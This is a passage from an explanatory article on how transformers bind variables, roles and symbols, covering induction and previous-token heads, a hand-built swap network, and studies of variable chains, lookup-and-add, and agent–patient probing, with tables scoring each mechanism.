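The example's answer swaps the strings on either side of V, so the correct continuation is J K L V F G. The symbols have no meaning and the strings vary in length, so a model can't solve the task using word knowledge or a fixed offset.

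The table shows what a simple induction head would suggest at each step, given only the last symbol.

| Last symbol | What followed it earlier | Correct next symbol | Operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| : | D | J | NextField |
| J | K | K | ContField |
| K | L | L | ContField |
| L | : | V | NextField |
| V | D, B and J | F | NextField |
| F | G | G | ContField |

Induction gives the correct next symbol in half of the steps, all in the middle of a string. Smolensky and colleagues call this operation ContField because it continues a field, their word for a slot in the pattern. The network locates the most recent symbol within the new question and copies the symbol after it, using the stored variable prev_symbol.

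The other operation, NextField, starts a new field. After L, the network has finished the "second string" field. It finds that field in the example's answer, where D E fills it, and identifies the separator as the next field. It then copies V, the symbol that fills the separator field in the new question. After V, the same two steps lead to the "first string" field and to F.

NextField still needs information from one position back. Each position stores the field label of the position before it, so the network can find the field that followed "second string" in the same way that an induction head finds the token that followed A. The only difference is that the filler is a label instead of a token. A previous-token head in a later layer of a trained model could also copy the label from the position before.

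But it can't create the labels. The hand-built network does that with a separate parser, which has 24 rules, compared with seven for generating the answer. One rule marks a symbol in the example's question as a separator if it occurs again in the later question. Attention in an ordinary language model can't look ahead in the text like this, so a trained model would have to find another way. The labels are arbitrary. Apart from those for the two markers, they are position numbers that the parser copies to every symbol in the field, and they serve as tags much as binding IDs do.

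Even this network can't build trees of arbitrary depth. It represents a constituent as a run of positions that share a label, with one set of labels for regions and another for fields, so the number of levels is fixed. Swap involves 11 of the 13 properties of symbolic computation that Smolensky and colleagues list. One of the other two is recursion, in which a constituent contains another of its own type.

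Tests on trained models gave mixed results. In September and October 2024, Smolensky and colleagues gave 12 language models 100 pattern-completion prompts each, made of random two-letter symbols. GPT-4 did best with 75%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 5%. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A small GPT-style transformer trained only on this task got 99.97% on new prompts of the kind it had trained on. It got 69% when the strings were longer than in training, 22% when the patterns had more slots, and less than 1% when the strings used symbols it had seen only in simple repetition exercises. Its solution depended on the symbols it had practised with, so it did not meet the first requirement.

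### Following a chain of variables

A transformer can learn to link items across a text without this weakness, at least for a small vocabulary. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer model with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line naming the variable whose value the model must give. If the assignments include "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", the value of w is 2, three steps away. Such chains were one to four steps long, and other chains served as distractors, some branching off from the correct one.

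Learning went through three phases. In the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a number, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it began favouring numbers on the first two lines, where long chains tend to begin. From about step 34,000, it learned to follow the chains, and its final accuracy on unseen programs was over 99.9%. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases.

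To find the mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and, like Oh and Demberg, copied vectors from the altered run into the original one. The number moved from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next, mostly in layers 6 to 9. The third attention head in layer 8 handled both the second and the third step, which suggests that the steps use a similar code. But the early shortcut survived for answers on the first line, where the model usually still sent the number straight to the end of the program.

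In a line such as "k = 2", the variable's name is two tokens before its value. Wu and colleagues found that a linear classifier could read the name at the value's position, so the model had stored a token from two positions earlier. They then swapped only the part of the vector that held the name with the corresponding part from another program. This intervention succeeded 87% of the time for names, and the same swap for numbers succeeded 92% of the time. This is close to the replacement needed for the third requirement. But they didn't identify which heads had stored the name. It could have come from two chained heads, from one head that attends two tokens back, or from attention that depends on content.

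The pairing is arbitrary in that any variable can have any value. The query can come many lines later, but the name and its value still have to be in the same short line. Wu and colleagues withheld 10% of the variable–number combinations from training, and the model did about as well on those. It also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer wasn't on the first two lines. A 12-layer model could not do this by resolving one step per layer, so it presumably resolves several steps at once.

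The model doesn't seem to keep a full table of variables. Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered at most 31% of the assigned values, and recovered the complete state of the program only 9% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs for the answer.

### Looking up a number and adding it

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, studied a case in which the stored token is exactly one back. They trained a transformer with two layers and one head per layer to add numbers modulo 59, where either number could be a variable assigned earlier. They left the equals sign out of the assignments, so a typical input is

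c 1 f 17 a 42 + f 19 =

and the answer is 17 + 19 = 36.

In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the position of 17 also holds *W*(f). The final "=" attends to the two items after the plus sign, so it holds copies of f and 19. In the second layer, "=" attends to the position of 17, because both positions contain *W*(f). The head responsible matches two stored copies, unlike an ordinary induction head. It also attends to the 19, which is already a number, and the neurons that follow do the addition. The lookup and the arithmetic are separate parts, since these neurons got 99.94% of the sums right when Exoo and colleagues gave them the copies of two numbers directly, without any variables.

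The model got over 98% right on every type of sum. It got 99.6% on sums with variables in places where Exoo and colleagues had never put them during training, and 99.4% on pairs of numbers that it had never added in any form.

The previous-token attention here is less general than it looks. It combines a tendency for numbers to attend to variables with a tendency to attend to later positions. In this format, the position just before the number always scores highest among those where a variable could occur, so the model never had to learn to attend one position back regardless of which token is there.

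The model also learned to handle some variables later than others. It could look up most variables by about step 5,400, but until step 14,500 it failed completely when b was the second item in the sum, a combination missing from its training. The "=" token attended to b less than to other variables. This had stopped by step 16,000. In another run, the same delay occurred with a different variable.

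Addition also doesn't depend on the order of the two numbers. The neurons receive the sum of the numbers' copies, which loses that order, but the order would matter for a subtraction such as 4 − 7.

### Agents and patients

Grammatical roles are harder because no offset corresponds to them. Dawlah and colleagues tested this with sets of four sentences in which the doctor is either the agent or the patient of "treat" and comes either first or second. They asked the model who treated someone and compared the probabilities of "doctor" and "lawyer". A positive log-odds value in the table means the model favoured "doctor".

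| Sentence | Role of the doctor | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | −2.38 |

The model gets all four right. The word before "doctor" is always "the", apart from the capital letter at the start of a sentence, so an ideal previous-token head stores the same thing at "doctor" whether the doctor is the agent or the patient. Neighbouring words such as "by" or "was" contain clues, but the model has to combine them to work out the role.

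The probes described earlier showed that the result of that work is present in the residual stream. At the last token of the sentence, they were 97.5% to 98.9% accurate in the three models. Word order alone could not have produced this accuracy, since both roles occurred equally often in both positions.

These figures are for probes tested on the same pairs of entities they were trained on, not on new pairs as stated earlier. For new pairs, accuracy at the last token fell to 28%, well below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the probing setup. At the entity's own token, accuracy was between 59% and 64%. Even a perfect probe could reach only about 75% there in sentences like those in the table, because "The doctor" could be followed by either "treated" or "was treated". Still, the evidence that the same role code is used for every filler is much weaker than the near-perfect accuracy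 suggested.

It is also unclear whether the models use the information the probes detect. Dawlah and colleagues pushed the vectors along a direction fitted to the role, and this changed the binding no more than control pushes did. A separate check on their editing method failed in all three models, so the method may have been too weak.

### How the write scores

The scores below are for the previous-token write itself. The last column lists what other mechanisms add, whether or not they use that write.

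| Requirement | Score | Reason | What richer mechanisms add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One role code for every filler | Partly met | One matrix serves every token, but some heads attend only to certain tokens, and the direct test on held-out tokens is missing. | The model of Exoo and colleagues eventually handled all its variables, but one of them much later than the rest. |
| 2. Made and read with fixed weights | Met | Models copy and match random tokens, most of which they cannot have seen together in training. | The model of Wu and colleagues also handled variable–number pairs withheld from training. |
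| 3. Effects of its own | Partly met | Removing or isolating the stored token has the expected effects, but the experiments did not replace it with another token. | Exchanging a variable name stored two places later succeeded 87% of the time in a small model. |
| 4. One filler in several roles | Partly met | A model can match a token with its stored copy and keep both when a token follows itself, but each further role needs another head. | Chained heads can supply "two back". Field labels let one string fill a slot in both a question and its answer. |
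| 5. Structures as fillers | Unmet | A head reads the stream before its own output enters it. | Chained heads give lists. The labels of Smolensky and colleagues give a fixed number of levels, in a hand-built network. |
| 6. Arbitrary pairs | Unmet | The write links only neighbours. | Matching on stored names, binding IDs, and codes for agent and patient can link items further apart. |
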